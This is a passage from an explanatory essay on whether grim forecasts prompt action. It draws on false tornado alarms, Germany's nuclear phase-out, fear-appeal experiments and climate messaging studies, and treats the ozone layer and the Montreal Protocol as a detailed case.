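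Casualties are the outcome that matters, so Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight than people's answers about what they would do. But false alarms were not assigned to counties at random, so counties with many of them may differ from others in ways the regression did not control for. It is also odd that a false-alarm ratio people can't perceive would change their behaviour, although years of sirens with no tornado might affect their habits even if nobody keeps count.

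The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the deadly 2011 season as confirmation of the effect. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false, and the meteorologist James Spann had no doubt that this killed people. But 80% is only slightly above the national figure, so we can't learn much from Birmingham about what a high rate of false warnings does.

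Even the highest of Simmons and Sutter's estimates is a much smaller effect than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether. But a partial effect can still matter a great deal. In the wolf example, suppose each false alarm also does 4 units of damage by slowing the response to the next one. Answering a real alarm still saves 100 − 1 = 99 units, but each false alarm now loses 1 + 4 = 5, so the villagers should tolerate at most 19 false alarms per real wolf instead of 99.

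Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size on tornado casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning of more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

### Precautions can kill people

Responding to a danger can also do harm directly. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, the German government immediately shut almost half of the country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year,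 mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion, over 70% of it from those deaths. That works out at nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value the researchers put on a life. They lowered their estimate of the total before publication.

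The closures also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident, and the cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of how large that reduction would have to be to justify their cost. Suppose an accident would cost €500 billion, an invented figure. Closures costing €3–8 billion a year would then be worthwhile only if they removed a yearly accident risk of 0.6–1.6%, or one accident every 60 to 170 years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

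A defender of pessimism can reply that the Germans were not pessimistic enough. They leaned towards the worse forecast about reactors but not about coal smoke, which kills people every year without making headlines. If they had also considered the worst consequences of closing the reactors, they might have closed coal plants first. This is a good reply, but Jonas can't easily use it. Rendall notes that Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the "apocalyptic" threats, and a rule that forbids any gamble with such a threat would have favoured the closures however much harm the smoke did.

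### Every course of action has a worst case

The German case suggests a more general objection, that people can imagine almost any action leading to disaster. Carbon emissions might wreck the climate, but the philosopher Neil Manson points out that cutting them might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist governments to power and so lead to nuclear war. If people must avoid every action that could end in catastrophe, they can neither cut emissions nor continue them.

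The problem is worst if the loss is infinite. Pascal argued that it is rational to try to believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs any finite sacrifice. But infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so every action with some chance of leading to heaven has the same infinite value. Likewise, every action with some chance of preventing an infinite catastrophe has the same infinite value, which gives us no reason to choose one over another. The economist William Nordhaus warned that people who reasoned this way could find themselves fighting preventive wars over power shifts they could barely discern in the distant future.

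Rendall replies that human extinction would be an enormous loss but a finite one, so probabilities still matter. Cutting emissions and continuing them could both end in disaster, but continuing them is much more likely to do so, and scientists can explain how. He would therefore apply Jonas's rule only to a few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as climate change and nuclear war. For those, he thinks people should rule out the gamble, because they might talk themselves into it if they recalculated each time.

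This repair works, but it turns Jonas's rule into a shortcut for the cost-loss rule with a very large *L*. It is also hard to apply. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any risk above one in a million, but nobody can reliably tell a risk of three in a million from one of three in ten million. Rendall accepts that such small risks can deserve attention. He thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million. He also admits that the rule will forbid much more if technology creates many more dangers of this kind. He answers that technological development would then be too dangerous, because people who keep running even small risks of extinction will eventually go extinct.

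### Optimism as a policy

Other writers reject leaning towards the worse forecast because they think it distracts people from solving problems. Karl Popper called optimism a duty, though he did not mean that things will turn out well. He thought that because the future is open and depends partly on what people do, they should work for a better world instead of prophesying evil.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. Since nobody can foresee future knowledge, as Popper also held, forecasts of doom tend to include future problems but leave out their solutions. Deutsch also denies that caution is safe, because a society that avoids new things will still meet dangers it did not foresee, and will know less when it does.

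Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, recommends what he calls "solutionism". He thinks complacent optimists and defeatist pessimists make the same mistake, since neither sees any reason to act. A solutionist admits that a problem is serious and tries to solve it.

Jonas would have noticed a weakness in Deutsch's argument. People gain knowledge largely by making and correcting mistakes, and nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Future knowledge may also create dangers, such as new weapons, that are as unforeseeable as its solutions. And people have to notice a problem before they can solve it, which pessimistic forecasts are often meant to help them do. Crawford can accept all of this because he objects to giving up, not to warnings.

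Someone can take a grim forecast seriously and still consistently act as if the problem has a solution. This kind of optimism is a bet, which can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If looking for a solution costs $1 million and finding it would be worth $100 million, the search is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. Similarly, it can be right to insure a house that one expects not to burn down.

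The two policies conflict when the proposed solution is itself something to fear. Jonas saw nuclear reactors as a threat to humanity, but they also generated electricity without coal smoke. Deciding whether to close them required estimates of how likely an accident was and how many people the smoke would kill, because telling people to be cautious or hopeful would not have settled the question.

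## Experiments and surveys on whether fear makes people act

Jonas, Dupuy and Crawford each relied on a claim about what makes people act, and psychologists have tested similar claims in hundreds of experiments. The psychologists randomly choose who sees a frightening message, so they can observe how people behave without it, while historians have to guess what people would have done without the fear.

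Psychologists call these messages fear appeals. A fear appeal describes the harm that will come to people who ignore its recommendation, as in "If you keep smoking, you may get lung cancer." It is a conditional forecast, usually of harm to the reader. The experiments test whether people believe such forecasts and act on them, but not whether the action prevents the harm. Belief and action are two of the four links between a forecast and an averted disaster.

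### Witte's model of fear

Early researchers disagreed about how much fear a message should contain. Some thought more fear always motivates people more. Others, including Carl Hovland and Irving Janis in the 1950s, thought that people shut out a message that frightens them too much, so moderate fear works best. Experiments supported both views.

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, the communication researcher Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear sometimes works and sometimes fails. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message and never consider the remedy. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident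 of both try to control the danger by taking the action. People who doubt either one remain frightened and try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying the risk.

The Communication Initiative, a network for people who run public campaigns, applies the model to an anti-smoking message that describes the threat and offers no help. Such a message is likely to work for non-smokers and fail for smokers, because non-smokers only have to carry on as they are, while smokers have to quit, which many have already tried and failed to do.

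Witte applied the model to environmental risks as well as health in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). In its strong form, the model implies that someone who vividly describes a coming public disaster but can't suggest anything to do about it would make people less likely to act than if they had heard nothing.

### The average effect of a frightening message

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. It covers 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder message or none. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages moved people towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of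 the comparison group.

The average effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about either kind of efficacy, and 0.21 when it didn't. So Witte was right that efficacy matters, but the strong form of the prediction failed, because messages without efficacy statements still had a positive effect on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

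Some individual experiments did fit the strong form. In a study of a message about bulimia, Smalec and Klingle (2000) found that fear lowered compliance by 0.60 standard deviations when efficacy was low and raised it by 1.40 when efficacy was high. Each comparison had only 22 people. But in Wurtele and Maddux's (1987) experiment on exercise, fear had a slightly larger effect with no efficacy message (1.42) than with a full one (1.22). Small experiments often give extreme results in both directions, which is a good reason to rely on the average.

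Tannenbaum and colleagues compared moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones across 21 samples and found no difference in their effect, though the estimate was imprecise. If this is right, forecasters who exaggerate an already frightening danger gain nothing and risk their credibility. Fear had about twice as much effect on people asked to do something once, such as get vaccinated, as on people asked to keep doing something, such as exercise. It may therefore do less to protect people from dangers like floods, which they have to keep guarding against.

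These findings also count against Dupuy's claim that people disregard any forecast with an "unless" in it. An efficacy statement in effect spells out the "unless", and readers who saw one were more likely to act. The meta-analysis had no category for messages like Noah's, which present the disaster as already settled, so it doesn't test Dupuy's remedy.

Comparing 0.43 with 0.21 has a weakness, because experiments with efficacy statements may differ from the others in many ways, such as the disease they are about. To address this, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separately analysed 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied efficacy within a single experiment. Frightening messages with efficacy information worked 0.79 standard deviations better than equally frightening messages without it.

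Bigsby and Albarracín also tried to find out which kind of efficacy matters. In their full set of 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message explained that the action works. Assuring readers that they were capable of it made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. (The overall figure does not independently confirm the 2015 result, since Albarracín worked on both analyses and they share most of their experiments.)

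The effect also varied greatly by topic. It was 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.27 for messages about smoking, but only 0.06 for messages about the environment, which were tested in 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. An effect of 0.06 means that a typical person in the frightened group scores higher than about 52% of the comparison group, when no effect would mean 50%. The free-rider problem may explain the difference, since people who go for cancer screening protect themselves, while the benefit of giving up a car is shared by everyone and too small to notice. There may be other reasons, because the messages and the requested actions also differed between topics.

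### Intentions and behaviour

Some psychologists still think that fear appeals do more harm than good. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues revived the dispute in 2018 by arguing that these messages work only in very rare cases, which prompted at least seven published replies. Critics say that frightened people become defensive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

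Part of the disagreement is about which outcomes to count. Bigsby and Albarracín mention an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), which found an effect of 0.11 on behaviour. The estimate came from only eight comparisons and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In some fields, few researchers have measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, checked whether people were more likely to get the vaccine. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus either with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in uptake.

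A frightening message can change people's intentions more than their actions. Suppose it raises the share of people who intend to store emergency water from 50% to 61%, and half of those who intend to do it actually do. The share who store water then rises from 25% to 30.5%, which is half the increase a survey of intentions would show. If the people persuaded by the message are less likely than the others to follow through, the effect will be smaller still.

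### Gloomy messages about the climate

Experiments on climate messages are more relevant than experiments on cancer screening to the dispute about prophets of doom, because nobody can prevent climate change alone. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes an active debate among psychologists over whether cautionary depictions of the future motivate or discourage people.

The largest test so far supported both sides. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 participants in 63 countries either to one of 11 messages or exercises that experts had proposed or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

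One of the 11 was deliberately gloomy. Participants first rated how anxious, helpless and hopeful they felt. They then read that climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected, and that people who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas had hardly begun to grasp the terrors ahead. They also saw matching pictures, then rated their feelings again. The researchers measured four outcomes.

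| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Average effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement with four statements, from 0 to 100 | Little or none (the best message raised belief by 2.3%) |
| Support for climate policy | Agreement with nine statements, from 0 to 100 | Little or none (the best exercise raised support by 2.6%) |
| Sharing information | Willingness to post a fact about food and emissions | 12.1% more sharing, the largest rise of the 11 |
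| Planting trees | Pages completed of a dull number-spotting task, each of which paid for one tree | Fewer trees |

*The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, an Undark essay by the journalist Katarina Zimmer, oversimplifies the result by citing it as evidence that purely catastrophic messages motivate people less than messages about solutions. The gloomy message made people more willing to share information than any of the others did.

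The post that people were asked to share, though, stated that leaving meat and dairy out of two meals in three could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. So the participants had just read something frightening and could now pass on a remedy with almost no effort, which is roughly the situation in which Witte's model predicts that fear will work. The researchers also left out people who didn't use social media, about a third of the sample.

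The fall in tree planting is harder to explain. Writing in Scientific American, members of the team suggested that individual action can seem futile to someone who has just heard how large the problem is. But the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience rather than been discouraged by fear. One of these exercises was not frightening at all. It asked participants to write a letter, to be read by a child in 2055, about their efforts to protect the planet. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five of the other exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not.

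The gloomy message appeared to reduce support for policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, but they had little influence on the average because most participants already believed strongly in it. They may matter more in politics, where a government that wants to act against a danger often needs the consent of people who doubt it. The finding about this group is less secure than the averages because the researchers had to estimate how much participants had believed beforehand.

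In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for the American participants. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that the public needs fear, or that it needs hope.

A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), tested another popular approach, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint. The oil company BP was the first to develop and promote tools for this, and the US Environmental Protection Agency now promotes them too. Learning how much they contributed to climate change did not change people's behaviour.

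### Does good news work better?

The year 2014 was the first in 40 years in which global carbon emissions did not grow. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether such hopeful news would encourage people to do more. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

The optimistic message didn't increase people's sense that they could make a difference, although its supporters had predicted it would. It made climate change seem less risky and so less distressing, and it was less successful than the pessimistic message at increasing people's motivation to help. In a separate study of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions about climate change correlated much more strongly with motivation than hope did.

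This is consistent with the finding that efficacy statements help. People who hear that emissions have stopped growing may conclude that action works, but they may also conclude that others are already solving the problem. An efficacy statement such as "this vaccine prevents tetanus" gives unvaccinated readers no reason to leave the problem to others. Forecasters who want to prevent a disaster therefore have reason to be hopeful about the remedy and frank about the danger.

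### Pessimism as a personal strategy

Some people seem to do better when they expect the worst. In 1986, the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a strategy they called defensive pessimism, in which students who had usually done well still expected to do badly and used their anxiety to prepare for everything that might go wrong. In one experiment, before a set of puzzles, they told some of these students that they should expect to do well given their record. Those students did worse than defensive pessimists who received no encouragement.

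Undark describes a 2008 experiment with a similar result, in which defensive pessimists did poorly at a word puzzle after imagining that things would go well and much better after imagining that they would go badly. In another study, which followed university students for over four years, defensive pessimists had higher self-esteem than other anxious students and eventually became almost as confident as the optimists. Since both groups were anxious, the benefit probably came from how defensive pessimists used their anxiety, predicting failure and then working to prevent it.

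Gabriele Oettingen, also a psychologist, has studied a technique called mental contrasting, in which people imagine a wish coming true, such as getting a better mark, and then imagine what stands in the way. In her experiments, some participants did this, while others imagined only the success or only the obstacle. Those who imagined both became more committed to the goal if they thought success was likely, but less committed if they thought it unlikely. The other participants' commitment depended much less on how likely they thought success was. The technique therefore leads people to work toward goals they think they can reach and give up on the others.

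These strategies may not work for public dangers. A student who worries about an exam can study tonight and will get most of the benefit, while a citizen who worries about nuclear war can do very little alone. Mental contrasting might make such citizens less active, because each could correctly conclude that their own effort had almost no chance of success, although together they might have changed a government's policy. Defensive pessimism is also a habit that some people already have, so it doesn't follow that frightening an optimist would help. Undark reports that there are no data on how defensive pessimists respond to collective problems such as climate change.

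The comparison with the anxious student fits better for people who have some control over the danger. An engineer who goes through every way a levee could fail, and then strengthens it, is in much the same position. If pessimism as a strategy protects the public, it probably does so mainly through people like that.

### What gloomy people do

Researchers rely on surveys to study lasting pessimism because an experiment can't change people's outlook for years. In April 2024, Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,053 Americans about what she calls an apocalyptic mindset, the belief that America's future is bleak and uncontrollable. Writing for the university's Center for Political Studies, she says she measured it with five questions, including how bright or dark people expected the future to be and how possible it would be to overcome the country's problems.

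The average score was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most pessimistic. Most respondents said they were very or extremely motivated to vote in that year's presidential election, but motivation was up to 10% lower among the most pessimistic third. Pessimistic people also did less, or planned to do less, of activities such as attending rallies, donating to campaigns and talking to others about voting. The scale predicted this participation about as well as income did, and better than age or education. Goods did not find out who actually voted.

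She found no difference between supporters of the two parties, so the scale doesn't simply measure dislike for whoever is in power. She suggests that people who expect the worst and therefore withdraw from politics may fulfil their own prediction by making political solutions less likely. That would be the opposite of what defenders of pessimism claim.

But Goods's scale combines two beliefs, that the future is bleak and that nobody can do much about it. Under Witte's model, the second would discourage action more. A 2019 study by Matthew Ballew, Brittany Bloodhart and others, described in Undark, comes closer to separating them. It used a survey of 1,310 American adults taken during the Obama administration, and focused on people who believed that climate change was happening. Some had what the researchers call constructive doubt, such as the belief that most people are unwilling to take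 action. Others had fatalistic doubt, such as the belief that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature".

People with more constructive doubt were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies, while people with more fatalistic doubt were less willing. Among hopeful beliefs, confidence that humanity would rise to the occasion went with more willingness to act, and confidence that nature would solve the problem went with less. Willingness to act seems to depend on whether people think human action could make a difference, which both optimists and pessimists can believe.

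Undark also mentions a survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which people distressed by climate change were more likely to take collective action against it, or to say they would. This is compatible with Goods's result, because a person can be very distressed about a danger without thinking it is beyond control.

Some commentators fear that warnings are turning worry into fatalism. *"I have no future"*, an article on "climate doomism", argues that believing it is too late to act produces despair and undermines action. In the terms used earlier, doomism is an unconditional forecast. But it does not seem to be spreading in the United States. The social scientist John Kotcher told Undark that the share of Americans who think it is too late to act on climate change has stayed at around 13% for years.

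### What a correlation leaves open

None of these surveys can show that worry causes action or that despair prevents it. The influence may run the other way. People who join a climate campaign read a lot about the climate, and may become more worried as a result. People who have given up on politics for some other reason may come to think that the country's problems can't be solved.

Something else may also cause both worry and action. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of a group of 1,000 people follow the news closely. Of those 500, 60% are worried about a danger, and 40% of the worried and unworried alike take action. Of the other 500, 20% are worried, and 10% of the worried and unworried alike take action.

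| | Worried | Of whom act | Not worried | Of whom act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the news** | 300 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| **Don't follow the news** | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| **Everyone** | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

A survey of the whole group would find that worried people were over 60% more likely to act, even though worry had no effect on anyone. Researchers can adjust for news reading if they asked about it, but there may always be another factor they didn't ask about that affects both worry and action. In Goods's survey, for example, a long illness might make people gloomier about the future and also keep them away from rallies.

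### From volunteers to public disasters

Experiments avoid this problem, but most follow people only briefly. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report when outcomes were measured, 194 were measured on the day people saw the message. In the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, the effects were at least as large, so fear does not necessarily wear off within hours. But preventing a famine or building flood defences can take years. Over that time people hear many warnings and may respond less to each one, as may have happened with tornado sirens.

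Fear may also teach people less when they have never faced the danger. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a 2013 meta-analysis of road-safety research, discusses a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions guide behaviour mainly by helping people learn from what they have done. A driver who overtakes on a bend and narrowly escapes a crash is frightened, thinks about the mistake, and resolves not to repeat it. People who read a forecast of a famine or a nuclear war have no such mistake of their own to learn from.

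The participants are also rarely the people who could avert a public disaster. About half the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and 80% of the messages were about health. A student who plants one fewer tree after reading a gloomy message makes almost no difference to the climate. Much of the power to act on climate change belongs to others, such as fossil fuel companies. The British Psychological Society points to a *Guardian* investigation that linked 20 of these companies to a third of all greenhouse gas emissions.

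Ordinary people can influence those in power. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe public support as the best predictor of whether governments adopt climate policies, and a warning that people pass on may reach a voter or an official who would otherwise have missed it. In their experiment, a gloomy message made people more willing to share information but did little, on average, to increase their support for policy. These experiments did not test how ministers or company directors respond to grim forecasts. Officials have budgets and staff, so they may have much better reason than a volunteer to believe they can do something about the danger.

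## The ozone layer: a modelled world without the treaty

Governments and companies acted on a grim forecast about the ozone layer, and scientists have since simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. The ozone layer lies roughly 15–30 km above the ground and absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy part of the layer. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and had been increasing production by 12–17% a year.

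### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere. This made them safe to use indoors, but it also means that they last for decades. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, which contains most of the world's ozone, and there ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

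ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the steps many thousands of times. Bromine, which comes partly from the halons used in fire extinguishers, does the same and destroys about 60 times as much ozone per atom.

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in stable compounds that do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles turn these compounds into reactive ones. When the sun returns in spring, the reactive compounds destroy nearly all the ozone at some heights within weeks, which Molina and Rowland did not foresee.

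CFCs take about five years to reach the upper stratosphere and remain in the atmosphere for decades. If governments had waited for unmistakable damage before acting, people would have lived with that damage, and further damage, for most of a lifetime.

### From a paper to a treaty

Consumers, companies and governments acted within a few years, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone that they could blame on CFCs. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would give up CFCs, and Oregon passed a law banning them in aerosols. A federal ban on most aerosol uses took effect in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans.

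Then the effort stalled. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to 2–4%. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third, a loss now known as the Antarctic ozone hole. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In London in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought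 the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries got later deadlines and money from a shared fund.

The treaty also dealt with the free-rider problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could not leave the cuts to others and then take over their market.

### The world avoided

The action may still have been unnecessary. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues tested whether modern models would still predict the huge ozone losses that scientists had feared in the 1980s. Their paper, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere that calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together. The model links them because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone changes the temperature and winds,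 which affect how much more ozone is lost.

The researchers ran the model from 1974 to 2065, with production of CFCs and similar chemicals growing by 3% a year. In this scenario, Molina and Rowland never gave their warning, so the simulation leaves out the forecast as well as the treaty. For comparison, they ran it with the emissions expected under the treaty, and again with chlorine fixed at its 1960 level.

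In the modelled world without controls, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Scientists usually define the Antarctic ozone hole as the area where the ozone overhead measures less than 220 Dobson units. The global average fell below that level shortly before 2040. The Arctic had an ozone hole by 2020.

In the model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics declined slowly until the early 2050s, then collapsed to almost zero by 2058. Rising air had cooled that region until chlorine began to react there as it does over Antarctica. The loss of ozone cooled the air further, which sped up the reactions.

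The team also calculated how much ultraviolet light would reach the ground at noon on a clear midsummer day in the northern mid-latitudes, where many people live. The UV index, on which 11 and above counts as extreme, rose to nearly 15 by 2040 and to more than 30 by 2065. A fair-skinned person would then burn in about five minutes instead of 15. DNA-damaging ultraviolet light increased by about 550% between 1980 and 2065.

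Ocean temperatures in the model followed a standard climate scenario and did not respond to the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases. The model also had no proper chemistry for the lower atmosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light might have changed how long some of the gases lasted.

Rolando Garcia, Douglas Kinnison and Daniel Marsh (2012) addressed the first problem by using a different model, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, coupled to a deep ocean. In their simulation, ozone again collapsed worldwide by the middle of the century. They found that reactions on particles in the lower stratosphere hastened the collapse but weren't needed to cause it. By 2070 the extra greenhouse gases had also warmed the simulated surface by more than 2°C in the tropics and about 6°C in the Arctic. Because these results agree with those of Newman's team, an error in one model's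 chemistry or winds is a less likely explanation for the collapse. Both teams assumed that emissions would have kept growing, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption.

Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) had already estimated how different levels of control would affect skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe.

| Controls on CFCs | Projected skin cancer rates |
|---|---|
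| None | Four times as high by 2100 |
| The Montreal Protocol as signed in 1987 | Twice as high by 2100 |
| With the Copenhagen changes of 1992 | A peak about 10% higher, around 2060 |

Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) later estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14% of the total. This is much smaller than a quadrupling would suggest, partly because skin cancer takes decades to develop. The projections for 2100 are less certain because people who burned in five minutes would probably cover up or stay indoors.

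### Would emissions have kept growing?

The simulation shows what would happen to ozone at a given level of CFCs, but the level itself is a guess about economics. At 3% growth a year, the world would have been making nearly 15 times as many CFCs in 2065 as in 1974. That rate is much slower than the growth before 1974 and close to the rate at which the world economy has grown since. Hundreds of millions of households in Asia have bought their first refrigerator or air conditioner in that time. Michael Prather and colleagues, whose earlier study Newman and colleagues set out to update, had assumed growth of 5–7% and found a 10% loss of ozone as early as 1999.

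The simulation is still useful to readers who think 3% growth is too high. Ozone fell roughly in proportion to the increase in chlorine and bromine, so slower growth would have delayed each stage of the damage. If emissions had stopped growing early enough to hold chlorine and bromine at their simulated 2020 level, ozone loss would have stayed near 17%.

A gap in the treaty provides some evidence of how the use of ozone-depleting chemicals might have grown without it. The treaty does not restrict those that factories use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), that production would decline. Instead, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that about 3.6% now escapes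 and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. That is about 4% a year. The comparison with a world without the treaty is imperfect, because factories use some of these feedstocks to make the replacements for CFCs, so the treaty itself created part of the demand.

Companies might have switched away from CFCs for their own reasons. This is most plausible for spray cans, because hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were cheaper. But manufacturers had known about hydrocarbons for years and had mostly kept using CFCs, which don't catch fire, until the warning.

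For refrigeration and air conditioning, the replacements cost more than CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986, as international limits became likely, it resumed the research and came out in support of limits. As sceptics have suggested, DuPont may well have expected to profit by replacing CFCs, which any competitor could make, with new patented chemicals. But customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs, so the profit depended on regulation. DuPont's interests therefore help to explain why governments reached agreement so easily, but they don't show that emissions would have fallen without an agreement.

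A stronger objection is that nobody would have let the damage continue until 2065. British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs, so they would have found the hole anyway. People would have looked for the cause, and probably found it well before a third of the ozone layer was gone. The 67% loss is the result if people never act, but without Molina and Rowland they would most likely have acted late.

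Scientists firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine only about two years after its discovery, because they had spent the previous decade studying what chlorine does in the stratosphere. Without that work, they might have needed five or ten years longer, though the delay is hard to estimate.

The early warning also held down emissions in the meantime. Reported production of the two main CFCs was no higher in 1985 than in 1974. If it had kept growing by even 12% a year, the low end of the earlier range, it would have been about three and a half times as high. Some slowdown was likely anyway, but without the warning, people would probably have discovered the hole when much more chlorine was already on its way up. The forecast therefore probably made the damage peak earlier and at a lower level. That is a large benefit, though much smaller than the difference between a 67% loss of ozone and what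 actually happened.

### Forecast or measurement?

The case for pessimism depends on people having acted because of the forecast, and the order of events supports this. The aerosol bans came at least seven years before anyone reported the hole, so the forecast must have prompted them. Shoppers could also respond easily, by buying a different can or a roll-on deodorant at little or no extra cost. This fits the experimental finding that frightening messages work better when people hear about an effective remedy, although nobody measured how frightened the shoppers were.

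The 1987 treaty is harder to classify. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators did not rely on the Antarctic ozone hole, because scientists had not yet explained it. The research flights that tied it to chlorine were still under way when governments signed. On his account, the negotiators acted on a theory about future harm. But they had all heard of the hole, and it probably made some difference to what their governments would accept.

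Measurement clearly mattered more afterwards. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern mid-latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The complete phase-out followed two years later. Slaper's projections suggest that this second stage was important, since skin cancer rates would still have doubled under the treaty as first signed.

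The forecast alone led to bans on CFC spray cans. It then led to a promise to halve CFC use, probably with some help from the ozone hole. Governments abolished CFCs only after observed damage persuaded them to, though they were still acting to prevent further harm.

### Recovery so far

The United Nations publishes a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 edition's projection that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A news report, The Pulse of NH's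 *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), cites a later estimate for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s.

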